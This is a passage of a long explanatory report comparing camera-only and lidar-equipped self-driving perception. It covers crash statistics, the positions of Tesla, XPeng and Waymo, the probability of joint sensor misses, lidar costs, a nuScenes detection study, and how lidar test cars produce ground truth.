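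"As well as people do" can refer to the average driver, whose record includes drunk, sleepy and distracted people, or to a good driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter meaning, requiring safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". China's draft standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars sets performance thresholds instead. The system's sensing must reach 9 metres to each side of the car and farther ahead as speed rises, and the system must compensate when conditions get worse. The text contains no sensor requirements, according to Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026), which checked it after a rumour in June 2026 that the standard would make radar and lidar compulsory. A camera-only car can therefore qualify if it passes the tests.

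Beating the average driver is harder than it sounds. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, over more than three trillion miles of driving, or roughly one death per 80 million miles. Most human crashes also have little to do with the limits of eyesight. For the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, NHTSA investigated 5,470 US crashes between 2005 and 2007 and found that the last failure before the crash was the driver's in 94% of them. NHTSA classified those failures as follows.

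| Driver's last failure | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | not looking, distraction |
| Decision | 33% | driving too fast, misjudging a gap |
| Control of the car | 11% | oversteering |
| No action at all | 7% | asleep, taken ill |
| Other | 8% | |

About half of the recognition failures happened because the driver didn't look properly, and most of the rest were due to distraction or inattention. Investigators recorded glare as the last failure in well under 1% of all crashes. So people often fail to see things, mainly because they aren't looking. However, the last failure is not the whole cause of a crash, and the survey predates the smartphone, which has probably made distraction more common.

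These figures are the best support for the camera-only case. A car that saw no better than a person, but watched every direction all the time and never fell asleep, could avoid many of the crashes in the first and fourth rows. It would be safer overall only if it didn't add too many mistakes of its own, and networks make some mistakes that people don't. Dickson describes an experiment in which a few small stickers caused a network to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

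Iain Whiteside of Five, a British developer of self-driving software, drew the opposite conclusion from crash statistics. He told Dickson that a significant part of the 33% of crashes caused by decision errors comes from misjudging speed and distance, which lidar measures precisely. But in NHTSA's more detailed figures, a misjudged gap or speed accounts for only about 3% of crashes. Whiteside's point about darkness is stronger. Fewer than a quarter of road miles are driven at night, but almost half of fatal crashes happen then, so a mile at night is about three times as deadly as a mile by day. Alcohol explains some of the difference and poor visibility some of the rest, so a system that only matched human eyesight would share its weakness in the dark.

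Tesla also argues from its own record. According to Longport's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript*, the 380,000 unsupervised miles that Elluswamy cited were free of major accidents. Miller reports that Tesla puts the average US driver at one major collision per 505,000 miles. At that rate, an average driver would have a 47% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one.

### Replies from XPeng and Waymo

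XPeng offers the most useful second opinion because it has tried both approaches. It began fitting lidar to its cars in 2020 and later removed it. Candice Yuan, a senior director at the company, said that "the lidar data can't contribute to the AI system", according to InsideEVs' *Why Xpeng Is Taking Tesla's Controversial Approach To Autonomy*. Gasgoo's *XPENG's He Xiaopeng* reports that at the launch of a car without lidar in May 2026, the company's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, declared lidar no longer a necessity in cars, citing computing power, larger models and dense camera coverage. Xianming Liu, who heads XPeng's AI work, was more cautious at the same event, saying that whether a car needs lidar depends on the manufacturer's approach.

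XPeng's driving network uses only cameras. In Electrek's *Xpeng spends $500M/year on AI training to beat Tesla FSD* (2026), Liu prefers them because they deliver dense information within a few milliseconds, whereas Liu estimates that processing lidar or radar data takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. But several recent XPeng models also carry three radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, which feed a separate system for emergency braking and steering. Asked whether cameras could become good enough to do without that system, Liu said, "We hope so, but to be honest, it's not possible," because even a system that is right 99.9999% of the time still makes mistakes. If that percentage described decisions made 30 times a second, the system would make about one mistake every nine hours.

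XPeng's cars therefore support the claim that a network can steer by cameras alone while a person supervises, but they don't justify removing every other sensor. Other Chinese carmakers are still buying lidar. Gasgoo's *Is LiDAR No Longer Necessary in the Automotive Sector?* reports that they installed 2.756 million main lidar units in 2025. Those installations show that lidar has become affordable, but not that the cars need it.

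Waymo responds with Thirumalai's point that AI can't use information its sensors don't capture. Measurements are needed to determine how often camera images lack that information. While training its models, Waymo found that they performed far better at perception with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed, but Axios gives no figures. Waymo also designed its cameras to work alongside the other sensors, so results without those sensors may understate how well a car designed around cameras could perform.

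### What the argument proves

Human drivers prove that lidar isn't necessary for driving at a human standard, because people reach that standard without it. A machine that sees and understands the road as well as a person does wouldn't need lidar either, but human driving doesn't prove that a particular car can do this. Tesla assumed for years that its HW3 cars could, and was wrong.

The argument from human driving also doesn't support Musk's claim that cameras are the "only way". One working method doesn't rule out others, and Kreiman points out that planes fly without copying birds. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, Musk also repeated Karpathy's point that roads are built for human sight. That is a good reason to fit cameras, but Waymo's cars have both cameras and lidar, so it doesn't help decide whether a car also needs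 lidar.

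## Whether adding lidar and radar makes perception safer

Adding lidar and radar could make a car safer even if cameras alone are good enough to drive with. How much safer depends on how often the extra sensors detect objects that the cameras miss, and on what the software does when the sensors' data conflict.

### Multiplying the miss rates

The case for several sensors rests on a simple piece of probability. Let p_C be the share of pedestrians that the camera software misses and p_L the share that the lidar software misses. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, then:

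P(both miss) = p_C × p_L

If two independent sensors each miss one pedestrian in 100, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. A third independent sensor with the same miss rate would reduce this to one in a million. Marc Pollefeys, a professor at ETH Zurich who has worked on camera-based driving, told IEEE Spectrum that the chance of three different sensors making the same mistake at once is vanishingly small. If each further "nine" of reliability takes ten times the effort, as Dolgov argues, adding an independent sensor is a relatively easy way to gain two.

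Without independence, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = p_C × q

Here q is the share of the camera's misses that lidar misses too. It equals p_L only if the misses are independent, and it is larger if the two sensors tend to fail on the same pedestrians. A common-cause failure is one in which a single condition makes two supposedly independent sensors fail together. For example, a parked van blocks both the camera's view of a child behind it and the lidar's pulses. A power fault can switch off both sensors. If the same labellers overlooked people in wheelchairs in the training data for both detectors, both may miss them on the road.

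Suppose two sensors each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and one in ten of each sensor's misses has a cause that affects both. Both sensors then miss the same pedestrian about 11 times in 10,000, compared with once if their misses were independent. Making all the other misses ten times rarer only lowers this figure from 10.8 to 10.0. Dolgov says the safety curve of a car with weak sensors flattens too early. By this arithmetic, the curve of a car with several sensors also flattens, at a level set by the shared causes.

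Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure. Thick dust can block both cameras and lidar, as it did in the 2005 desert race, but it rarely blocks radar.

### When two sensors disagree

Tesla objects first to combining data from different sensors. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Musk asked in an April 2021 tweet quoted in *Tesla all in for computer vision*. Futurism reported that Musk called this problem "sensor contention" in the 2025 post about Waymo and highways.

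Suppose the camera software and the lidar software each miss one pedestrian in 100 and each raise one false alarm every 100 hours, and that all these errors are independent. How often the combined system misses a pedestrian or raises a false alarm depends on the rule for braking.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed per 10,000 | False alarms per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 100 | 1 |
| Brake if either sensor reports something | 1 | 2 |
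| Brake only if both do | 199 | almost 0 |

A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses only the obstacles that both sensors miss, but it also brakes for false alarms from either one. If both sensors must agree, the car has fewer false alarms but more misses. A developer who adds a second sensor to catch more pedestrians therefore has to accept more phantom braking or find a subtler rule for combining the reports.

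The usual subtler rule is to weight each sensor by how much it can be trusted. For two distance readings x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best combination is:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If one sensor is typically off by 1 metre and the other by 5, the weights are 96% and 4%, and the typical error of the combination is 0.98 metres, so the noisy sensor barely helps. But if the software wrongly weights the two equally, the error grows to about 2.5 metres, much worse than the better sensor alone.

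In principle, an extra sensor can't make the best possible decision worse, because the software could always ignore it. In practice, engineers have to work out how much weight to give each sensor, and the right weights change with distance, weather and the kind of object. A mistake in the weights can harm perception more than the extra sensor improves it. Dolgov partly agrees, saying that more sensors bring "higher performance" but also "higher complexity", according to the longer quotation in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026).

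Waymo's cars combine data from their different sensors rather than choosing one sensor over the others. Dolgov told an audience of start-up founders that each kind of sensor has its own neural network stage, and that the software merges their outputs into a single view of the scene. Electrek quotes him as saying that the sensors are "not backups to each other".

Merging camera and lidar data helps most when the evidence from each sensor is weak. Suppose there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a pedestrian is standing in a dark spot by the kerb. A faint shape in the camera image triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A few stray lidar points, taken alone, do the same. If the software reports a pedestrian only above 30%, it would miss the pedestrian with either sensor alone. Together, the two clues multiply the original odds by nine, to 9 to 9, or 50%, so the software reports a pedestrian.

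This too assumes independence. If a bush produced both the faint shape and the stray points, multiplying the clues creates a phantom pedestrian.

### Why Tesla dropped radar in 2021

Karpathy defended the removal of radar in June 2021 at a workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), he said that Tesla's camera network had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was now "starting to contribute noise".

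The noise came largely from ordinary car radar measuring height badly. A bridge over the road and a lorry stopped under it can both look like a large stationary object straight ahead. *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on the talk, lists bridges that caused false slowdowns and manhole covers that reflected radar more strongly than the car in front and set off emergency braking. In another of Karpathy's examples, the radar lost track of a hard-braking car several times, so the Tesla behind it braked unevenly.

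Giving each sensor a fixed weight doesn't stop the software from treating a bridge over the road as something in the car's path. The radar may have measured the distance to the bridge perfectly. But the software also has to match each radar echo to an object in the camera image, and when the match is wrong, it combines good data from both sensors into a wrong result.

Karpathy's evidence is weaker than the explanation. The clips compared the new camera-only network with Tesla's older system, which combined a different network with radar. Tesla had trained the new network on a million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects, so its success could have come from the better network and data rather than from removing radar. A fair test would have compared the new network with and without radar, but TechTalks reports no such comparison. "A hundred times better" is also hard to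 interpret without knowing what was measured.

According to Electrek (2025), Tesla engineers tried and failed to persuade Musk to keep radar. The first cars without it shipped with some driver-assistance features "limited or inactive". Tesla kept using radar data offline to check the labels on its training videos. This is consistent with removing radar from the cars, because offline software can go over a whole recording to work out that an echo came from a bridge, which a car in traffic doesn't have time to do.

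The case against radar applies poorly to lidar, whose points include height and so distinguish a bridge from a lorry at once. Karpathy's objection to lidar in the same talk was mainly about maps. He described lidar-based driving as scanning every street beforehand and then locating the car in the scan, and called it "unscalable to collect, build, and maintain" such maps. The maps are a real burden, but a developer could use lidar without them, since a lidar detector can find a pedestrian on a street that nobody has mapped. Waymo describes its own maps as one more input alongside the sensors.

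### What a lidar costs in 2026

Price used to be the strongest practical argument against lidar. In 2021 Weinberger, the Cornell researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that cameras were "dirt cheap compared to lidar", so Tesla could put them in every car it sold. If it sold 500,000 cars, all of them would collect data, while its competitors relied on a few expensive test cars with paid drivers.

Car lidars now sell for around $200. KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong* gives that price for the ATX, made by the Chinese manufacturer Hesai. In 2022 Hesai was working towards $500, and it got lower by making its own lasers and receivers. Its company accounts show a similar average price. 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*, reports lidar revenue of 978 million yuan for the third quarter of 2026 on 729,700 units, or about 1,340 yuan ($200) each. That average includes some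 lidars for robots, but seven in eight units went into cars.

The price of lidar is still falling. In Hesai's (2026) second-quarter results, product revenue works out to about 1,370 yuan per unit, down roughly 30% from about 1,990 a year earlier. Part of the drop may reflect a shift towards cheaper models. Dolgov warned that betting against lidar on cost means betting on "a number that has a fairly short shelf life".

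A self-driving car needs more than one lidar. Hesai's management expects better-equipped cars to carry a long-range lidar and several short-range ones, worth $500 to $1,000 per car, according to Longport's *HSAI (Trans): SGI guide raised to 300 mn; breakeven in 2027*. For Weinberger's 500,000 cars, that comes to $250 million to $500 million a year. It is 1.3% to 2.5% of the price of a $40,000 car, before the cost of wiring, cleaning, calibration and extra computing.

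The cost calculation is different for robotaxis because they have better lidars and work all day. Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo vehicle will soon cost around $60,000, and estimates that Tesla's costs about $20,000 less. Over a working life of 200,000 miles, that difference is 10 cents a mile.

Cost no longer forces a carmaker to choose between lidar and a large fleet, and several carmakers in China have both. Cost still matters for the millions of Teslas already on the road, which nobody is going to refit with lidar.

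### Testing independence on 187,544 objects

Researchers can test whether cameras and lidar miss objects independently by counting the misses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran two published detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. StreamPETR used only images from the car's six cameras, and TransFusion-L used only lidar points. For each of the 187,544 objects that human labellers had marked, the researchers recorded whether each detector found it.

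The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object in 0.536 × 0.398 = 21.3% of cases. Both missed 31.2% of the objects, about 18,500 more than expected. The lidar detector missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector missed, but only 19% of those that the camera detector found.

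The table gives shares in per cent. The last column is calculated from the others and shows what the "neither" share would be if the misses were independent.

| Objects | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 21.3 |
| 0–10 m away | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
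| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 47.9 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 14.8 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 29.4 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 | 38.8 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 | 29.4 |

The sensors' misses are not independent in any row, and for cars the joint miss rate is almost double what independence would predict. Distance is one shared cause, since a distant object covers few pixels and returns few lidar points. But joint misses still exceed the prediction within each distance band, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The most likely other cause is one vehicle blocking the view of another.

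Adding a second sensor still helped a good deal. Lidar found 42% of the objects the camera detector missed, which cut the share of missed objects from 53.6% to 31.2%. If the two detectors' misses had been independent, the share would have fallen to 21.3%. Adding the camera to the lidar helped less, cutting the share from 39.8% to the same 31.2%.

The objects that only the camera detected were mostly small. A traffic cone was nearly six times as likely as a truck to be detected only by the camera, and the camera detector scored higher than the lidar detector on cones, 47.0% to 44.5%. A cone may return fewer than five lidar points, too few to recognise it, but still cover many pixels. This is also why detections made only by the camera peak between 10 and 30 metres, where lidar points are already sparse but the image is still sharp. The same pattern appeared in two other datasets, KITTI and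 Waymo's public recordings, where the camera alone found 11.2% and 14.8% of pedestrians but only 3.8% and 5.1% of cars.

Lidar's lead also varied with direction. The lidar detector found 7 percentage points more objects than the camera detector ahead of the car and 20 points more behind it. Cao and colleagues suspect the rear camera is the reason, because its wider lens captures each object with fewer pixels. If they are right, part of lidar's lead comes from the choice of lens, which a carmaker could change.

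### How far to trust the count

A miss in this study often means a badly placed detection. An object counted as found only if its predicted box overlapped the true one, seen from above, by more than 0.3 (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover). For a pedestrian whose box is 0.7 metres square, an error of 38 centimetres in distance is enough to fail. The two-camera example from earlier is off by 56 centimetres at 30 metres, so it would fail too. A car would brake for a pedestrian reported half a metre from the true spot, yet that pedestrian counts as missed. The rule is harder to meet with cameras than with lidar, and harder for pedestrians than for cars, whose boxes can be more than two metres off lengthways and still pass.

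Many of the objects also fall outside the official nuScenes benchmark, for which designers tuned the detectors. The benchmark ignores vehicles beyond 50 metres, pedestrians beyond 40, cones beyond 30, and anything that returned no lidar or radar echo. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) reports that this leaves roughly 122,000 objects in the same recordings, so the benchmark excludes about a third of the 187,544. This inflates the "neither" column, especially in the bottom distance band. It is also a common cause, but it comes from how researchers train detectors and is weak evidence about the sensors.

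The shares also depend on which detectors run. When Cao and colleagues replaced StreamPETR with two weaker camera detectors in turn, the share of pedestrians found only by camera fell from 13.7% to 9.5% and then to 6.4%. The images were the same each time, so better software alone more than doubled the camera's contribution. Newer camera networks would presumably raise it further, and a denser lidar than the 32-beam unit on the nuScenes car would raise lidar's contribution.

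Each object is scored in single frames, two per second, so a pedestrian missed in one frame and found in the next counts as one miss and one find. The study also leaves out false alarms. A car that acted on every report from either detector would reach the 31.2%, but it would also brake for both detectors' false alarms. Nor does the study break down its results by light or weather, the conditions in which a second kind of sensor ought to matter most. Fog and darkness could make the two detectors' misses either more or less independent.

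Two experiments on the same dataset address Musk's question of which sensor to believe. Cao and colleagues gave four existing detectors that combine camera and lidar a map of how much to trust each sensor at each spot around the car, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. The map raised the benchmark score of one detector, BEVFusion, from 68.5% to 69.6%. With a random map the score fell to 68.3%, and with the same extra training but no map it reached 68.8%. The map made no significant difference to GAFusion, which already adjusts how much it relies on each sensor. Relying too much on the wrong sensor therefore lowered the score by about one percentage point, and networks can learn much of how to balance the sensors themselves.

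Deniz and Koçyiğit's software checked each box from a lidar detector against the camera images and lowered the box's confidence if the cameras showed nothing of that kind there. This raised the score from 59.6% to 63.0% without any training. Both scores are averages over ordinary city driving, so they don't rule out rare conflicts between the sensors that end badly.

### Waymo's unpublished comparison

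Waymo is in a better position than any university to measure what each sensor adds, but it has published no details of the comparison that Thirumalai described to Axios, in which its models did worse with any sensor removed. It hasn't said which sensors it removed, in what combinations, on which roads or in what weather, or how it scored visibility. It also hasn't said whether it trained the reduced models on fewer sensors from the start, or trained them on all three and then removed one. A network that has learned to get distance from lidar will do badly without it, but that would be little evidence of how a network trained without lidar performs. Waymo's blog post accompanying the interview states that "the data is clear" but doesn't include the data. A table like the one from nuScenes, split by light and weather and drawn from 200 million driverless miles, would be far more useful.

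Dolgov's talk presented individual scenes, not totals. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera showed almost nothing while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In other scenes, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chased dogs across an unlit street. These scenes show that lidar sometimes detects people whom Waymo's cameras barely record, but Waymo chose them, and they don't show how often this happens. Dust can also blind lidar, as it did in the 2005 race.

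Dolgov also gives an example of a car losing a sensor altogether. A Waymo caught a tree branch that its wipers couldn't clear, and it used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. This matters for a car with nobody inside, which would otherwise have to stop where it was. This kind of redundancy is also the easiest to defend, because a branch on one sensor doesn't affect the others unless it covers them too.

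On the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026, Dolgov described a cameras-only system that Waymo had built from a general-purpose AI model. It drove "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but was orders of magnitude short of what driving without a human requires. Dolgov attributed the shortfall mostly to training, because the system had learned to copy recorded human driving without practising in simulation. Adding lidar would not have changed that, so the shortfall is weak evidence for lidar, although people sometimes cite it as such.

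### Two track tests with opposite results

Public tests of whole cars have supported both sides. In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a camera-only Tesla Model Y and a Lexus fitted with a Luminar lidar system through six staged hazards. The Lexus stopped for all six. The Tesla, with Autopilot on, stopped when a child-sized dummy stood in the road, ran into the road, or stood in front of dazzling lights. It hit the dummy in thick artificial fog and in heavy water spray, and it drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead.

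Luminar, which sells lidar, provided the Lexus. Rober used Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, but the company's claims about cameras rest on FSD. He also didn't measure how thick the fog was, so the result can't be matched to any real weather. When another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test with FSD, a Model Y with the HW3 computer failed to stop but a Cybertruck with AI4 stopped. Both used cameras alone, so at least part of what Rober's Tesla lacked was better software or cameras.

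In July 2025 the Chinese car platform Dongchedi tested the driver-assistance systems of 36 car models, many of them with lidar, in staged hazards on a closed highway and on city roads. The highway part had six scenarios, including a stopped vehicle revealed when the car in front swerved away, and roadworks at night. The Tesla Model 3 and Model X did best, passing five of the six, while several lidar-equipped cars passed three or fewer.

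Six scenarios are very few for ranking 36 cars. If every car had an even chance of passing each scenario, each would pass five or more about 11% of the time, so about four of the 36 would match the Teslas by luck. Two Teslas with similar software both scored five, which makes luck less likely but doesn't rule it out. Small differences in the timing of a staged swerve can also decide whether a car has room to stop.

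Neither test isolates the effect of the sensors, because the cars also differed in software, computers and brakes. Dongchedi's hazards were mostly visible to a camera, so the cars that failed had usually recorded the obstacle but reacted badly or late. Tesla's software handled these hazards better, and many carmakers that fitted lidar did badly on the highway test. In Rober's fog and spray, the cameras recorded little of the dummy, so lidar could add information that they missed.

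## What ground truth is and how lidar-equipped test cars produce it

Ground truth is a reference measurement of what was around a car, made with better instruments or more time than the car has. Developers treat it as correct when they score the car's software. Mark Rober knew that the Tesla had missed the dummy in the fog because he had put the dummy there himself, but a developer who wants to count the pedestrians that cameras missed on a public street needs ground truth to know who was there.

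A reference car is a test car that carries lidar or other extra sensors to produce ground truth for the sensors under test. Its lidar can supply ground truth even for a car model sold only with cameras.

### Three conditions for a useful reference

A reference has to be more accurate than the system it checks. When a developer subtracts the reference distance from the camera's distance, the difference contains the errors of both. If the camera is typically off by σ_C and the reference by σ_R, and the errors are independent, the typical difference is:

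√(σ_C² + σ_R²)

The difference between the camera's measurement and the reference overstates the camera's error by only 0.5% if the reference error is a tenth of the camera's, but by 41% if the two errors are equally large. When they are equal, it is also impossible to tell from a single difference which measurement was wrong. In the earlier examples, the lidar was off by 15 centimetres at 100 metres and the pair of cameras by 6.3 metres, so lidar is easily accurate enough to serve as the reference at long range.

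The reference's errors must also be independent of those of the system being tested. If both place a lorry 5 metres too far away, the difference is zero and the results don't show the error. Lidar is therefore a good reference for cameras in the dark but a poorer one in thick dust, which can obstruct both sensors.

Finally, developers have to collect reference data where the system will drive, in the same weather and light, and with the same cameras as customers' cars. Even perfect data from sunny Californian streets is of little use for judging how well the system perceives its surroundings in a Phoenix dust storm.

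These conditions conflict. In *Why Tesla Using LiDAR Is Way More Complex Than It Seems* (Ruffo, 2021), Dave Tokic of Algolux, which works on camera-based perception, described two ways to check a camera's distance estimates. One uses targets at known distances on a closed site, and the other uses lidar for moving objects. The closed site offers accuracy and independence, but it contains only the objects engineers thought to put there. Lidar on a public road is less exact, but it also records objects nobody expected.

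### Why cameras can't fully check themselves

A camera-only car can catch some of its own mistakes. Suppose it reports a parked van 100 metres ahead, drives 50 metres according to its wheel sensors, and then reports the van 60 metres ahead. At least one of the two estimates was wrong. If a pedestrian first appears in its reports 15 metres away on an open road, the software probably missed the pedestrian in earlier frames.

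Each of these checks relies on the cameras having succeeded in at least one frame. If the e-scooter rider whom Scale AI's labellers missed stayed in shadow the whole time, every frame would show an empty roadside, and comparing the frames would not reveal the error.

Running a larger network on the same video doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the car's network misses 3 of every 100 pedestrians, and a larger network on a server misses just 1, who is among those 3. A developer who uses the larger network as the reference will count 2 misses among 99 pedestrians, or about 2%, when the true rate is 3%. As the car's network improves, the measured rate falls towards zero, but the true rate falls only to 1%.

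Now suppose the reference comes from lidar and also misses 1 pedestrian in 100, but independently of the cameras. The 99 it finds are then a fair sample of all 100, and the car's network will miss about 3% of them. So a reference can give the right miss rate without finding everyone, provided the people it misses are no harder than usual for the cameras to detect.

### From a drive to a comparison

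The lorry that recorded the TruckDrive dataset is a useful example of a reference vehicle because Ghilotti and colleagues describe each stage of its data processing. It carried seven long-range lidars, three short-range lidars to cover the blind spots around the cab and trailer, ten radars and up to 15 cameras. Two satellite-positioning receivers and four inertial units, which measure acceleration and rotation, tracked the lorry's own movement.

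The engineers first have to synchronise the sensors. At highway speed an oncoming car closes at about 60 metres a second, so if the lidar scan and the photograph are 10 milliseconds apart, the car gets 60 centimetres closer between them. The TruckDrive lidars scan ten times a second, the radars 20 times, and the cameras five or ten times. The cameras were in sync with one another at 569,000 moments, and all three kinds of sensor were in sync at 475,000.

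Calibration then establishes where each sensor sits and which way it points. If the calibrated angle between a lidar and a camera is off by 0.1 degrees, the lidar points land 17 centimetres to one side at 100 metres. That is about a third of a pedestrian's width, so the software can match some of the pedestrian's points to the wall behind.

To combine scans from different moments, the software also needs the lorry's position at each moment. Ghilotti and colleagues corrected the satellite and inertial readings after the drive, and separately estimated the lorry's path by fitting each lidar scan to the ones before. Satellite positions don't drift over a long drive, but the corrected path can contain irregularities of a few centimetres, for example from bumps in the road. Scan fitting smooths these out but works poorly at high speed and where the surroundings have few fixed features. The team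 accepted a scan-fitted path only if fewer than ten of its positions lay more than 2 metres from the satellite track. Only 1,282 of the 3,828 recordings passed, so lidar alone was not a reliable way to locate the lorry, even with ten sensors.

Once the positions are settled, the software merges the lidar sweeps. A single sweep may return only a few dozen points from a road sign 100 metres away, but later sweeps fill in the gaps as the lorry approaches, and the merged cloud shows the sign's shape in detail. Moving objects would smear the merged cloud, because a car at 30 metres a second travels 3 metres between sweeps. The TruckDrive software separates them first. Its long-range lidars measure how fast each point approaches or recedes, and the software picks out points whose speed the lorry's own motion can't explain. This measurement alone can't reveal a vehicle crossing at right angles,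 which moves neither towards nor away from the lidar. The software then merges the fixed scenery across many sweeps and puts the moving objects back frame by frame.

Next, software tracks each object through the recording in both directions. *Technically Speaking*, from the driverless taxi developer Motional, gives the example of a pedestrian behind a tree. The car's software can't detect the pedestrian at that moment, but offline software can infer from the frames before and after that the pedestrian was there throughout. This is hindsight labelling, or producing labels offline from a whole recording so that later frames correct earlier ones. It also improves the boxes. From directly behind a van, the test car can measure its width but not its length. Once the car has passed the van, the software can apply the measured length to every earlier frame.

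People then check and correct the boxes. In TruckDrive, 165,000 of the 475,000 frames have labels. Its categories include one for groups of vehicles beyond the lidar's range, listed under "DontCare", the heading for objects that don't count in the results. Even after correction, the boxes contain errors, which affect the scores.

Finally, the developer runs the camera network on only the images from the same drive and tries to match each object it reports with a box from the reference. A box with no matching report is a missed object, and a report with no matching box is a false alarm. For matched pairs, the developer can also compare distance, size, direction and speed. Engineers can check the images for each miss and judge whether better software might have found the object.

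Ghilotti and colleagues built their lorry for research. A carmaker checking a product has to fit its reference car with the same cameras as the production car, in the same positions, because otherwise it would be testing a different camera setup from the one it sells.

### Training on the record and testing against it

Developers use ground truth to train networks and to evaluate them. In training, it provides the correct answers, such as lidar distances for a network that estimates depth. In evaluation, developers compare a finished network's output with ground truth for recordings that the network has never trained on.

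Motional uses the same offline software for training. When its output differs from that of the software in the car, the company can train the car's software on the offline result. This method has cut the time needed to label new drives from weeks to hours.

Developers can come to need lidar less for training. Random label errors do little harm, because boxes placed 20 centimetres too far away are largely offset by others placed too close. A developer with a network that estimates distance well can use it offline to label new video. An end-to-end network that learns to steer by copying human drivers depends more on recordings of good driving than on labelled boxes.

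Every new software version, camera, vehicle and city requires a new evaluation, because earlier results don't show what the cameras miss under the new conditions. The reference also has to improve as the network does, because it must remain more accurate than the network.

A developer that uses one lidar fleet for both training and testing can also miss errors in its ground truth. If the lidar gets no echo from a certain kind of black trailer and no labeller spots the trailer in the images, training teaches the network to ignore such trailers, and testing against the same lidar counts ignoring them as correct. Using a different type of sensor for some of the tests would expose this.

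### What Tesla has documented about its lidar cars

The clearest evidence of how Tesla uses its lidar-equipped test cars comes from its own *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023), which covers marked cars that Tesla owns and drives on public roads. The notice lists their sensors as "for example: cameras, radar, lidar, ultrasound". Tesla collects the data for "validation" and to improve how its products distinguish between objects, and the notice also mentions developing and training detection for driver assistance. The same page opens with Tesla's belief that AI for vision is the way to full self-driving.

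The notice doesn't state how many of the cars carry lidar. It also doesn't state that Tesla uses lidar to check the cameras' output, but this is a strong inference because Tesla sells no car with lidar and would have little other reason to record lidar data on a validation car.

Outsiders had suspected this for years. On 20 May 2021 a consultant photographed a Model Y with lidars on its roof in Palm Beach, Florida. Bloomberg confirmed with California's motor vehicle department that the number plate belonged to Tesla (*Tesla Tests Lidar, Which Musk Once Scorned*, Transport Topics). Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Tesla had a testing and development contract with Luminar, the American lidar maker that also supplied Rober's Lexus, but they didn't know what Tesla was doing with the sensors. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid thought Tesla was probably validating its cameras, since adopting lidar would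 devalue the million or so cars it had already sold.

In May 2024 Luminar told shareholders that Tesla had been its largest lidar customer in the first quarter, accounting for more than 10% of its $21 million revenue. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Was Luminar's Largest Sensor Customer in the First Quarter* (2024), Luminar's finance chief, Tom Fennimore, called Tesla's orders "more lumpy than recurring" and said of their purpose, "we can only speculate".

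Stumpf (2024), in *Tesla Is Anti-Lidar. So Why Is It This Lidar Company's Biggest Customer?*, divided the $2.1 million by $1,000 per sensor and got about 2,100 sensors, enough for 525 cars with four each. That looked like too many for validation, and Stumpf repeated guesses that the sensors were for the Cybercab, Tesla's humanoid robot or factory inspection. But the price is doubtful, because in 2021 Tokic thought that Luminar's high-end sensors probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $10,000 each, $2.1 million buys 210 sensors, enough for about 50 cars, which is a plausible validation fleet.

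Musk replied to the news on X, "We don't need them even for that anymore." The reply implies that Tesla had once needed lidar for "that", but reporters read the word differently. Stumpf took Musk to mean evaluation, in which the cameras' output is compared with lidar. Teslarati took him to mean training, under the headline *Tesla no longer needs LIDAR for ground truth data for FSD training* (2024). If Musk meant training, Tesla could still be driving lidar cars for checks. If he meant evaluation, his reply is hard to reconcile with the lidar cars people have photographed since.

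Five months later, shortly before Tesla unveiled its robotaxi, Klender (2024), in *Tesla Model X testing mule spotted with LiDAR rig*, published pictures of an engineering car in Northern California with what looked like the same Luminar sensors as in 2021. In 2025, two Model Ys with equipment on their roofs appeared in Austin shortly before Tesla's taxi service opened there in June. The fan site Tesla Oracle identified the equipment on one of them as lidar in *Multiple Tesla Model Ys with Robotaxi validation equipment spotted in Austin*. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla robotaxi validation vehicles spotted in Phoenix* shows Tesla engineering cars with roof lidars in Phoenix while the company was waiting for permission to run taxis there.

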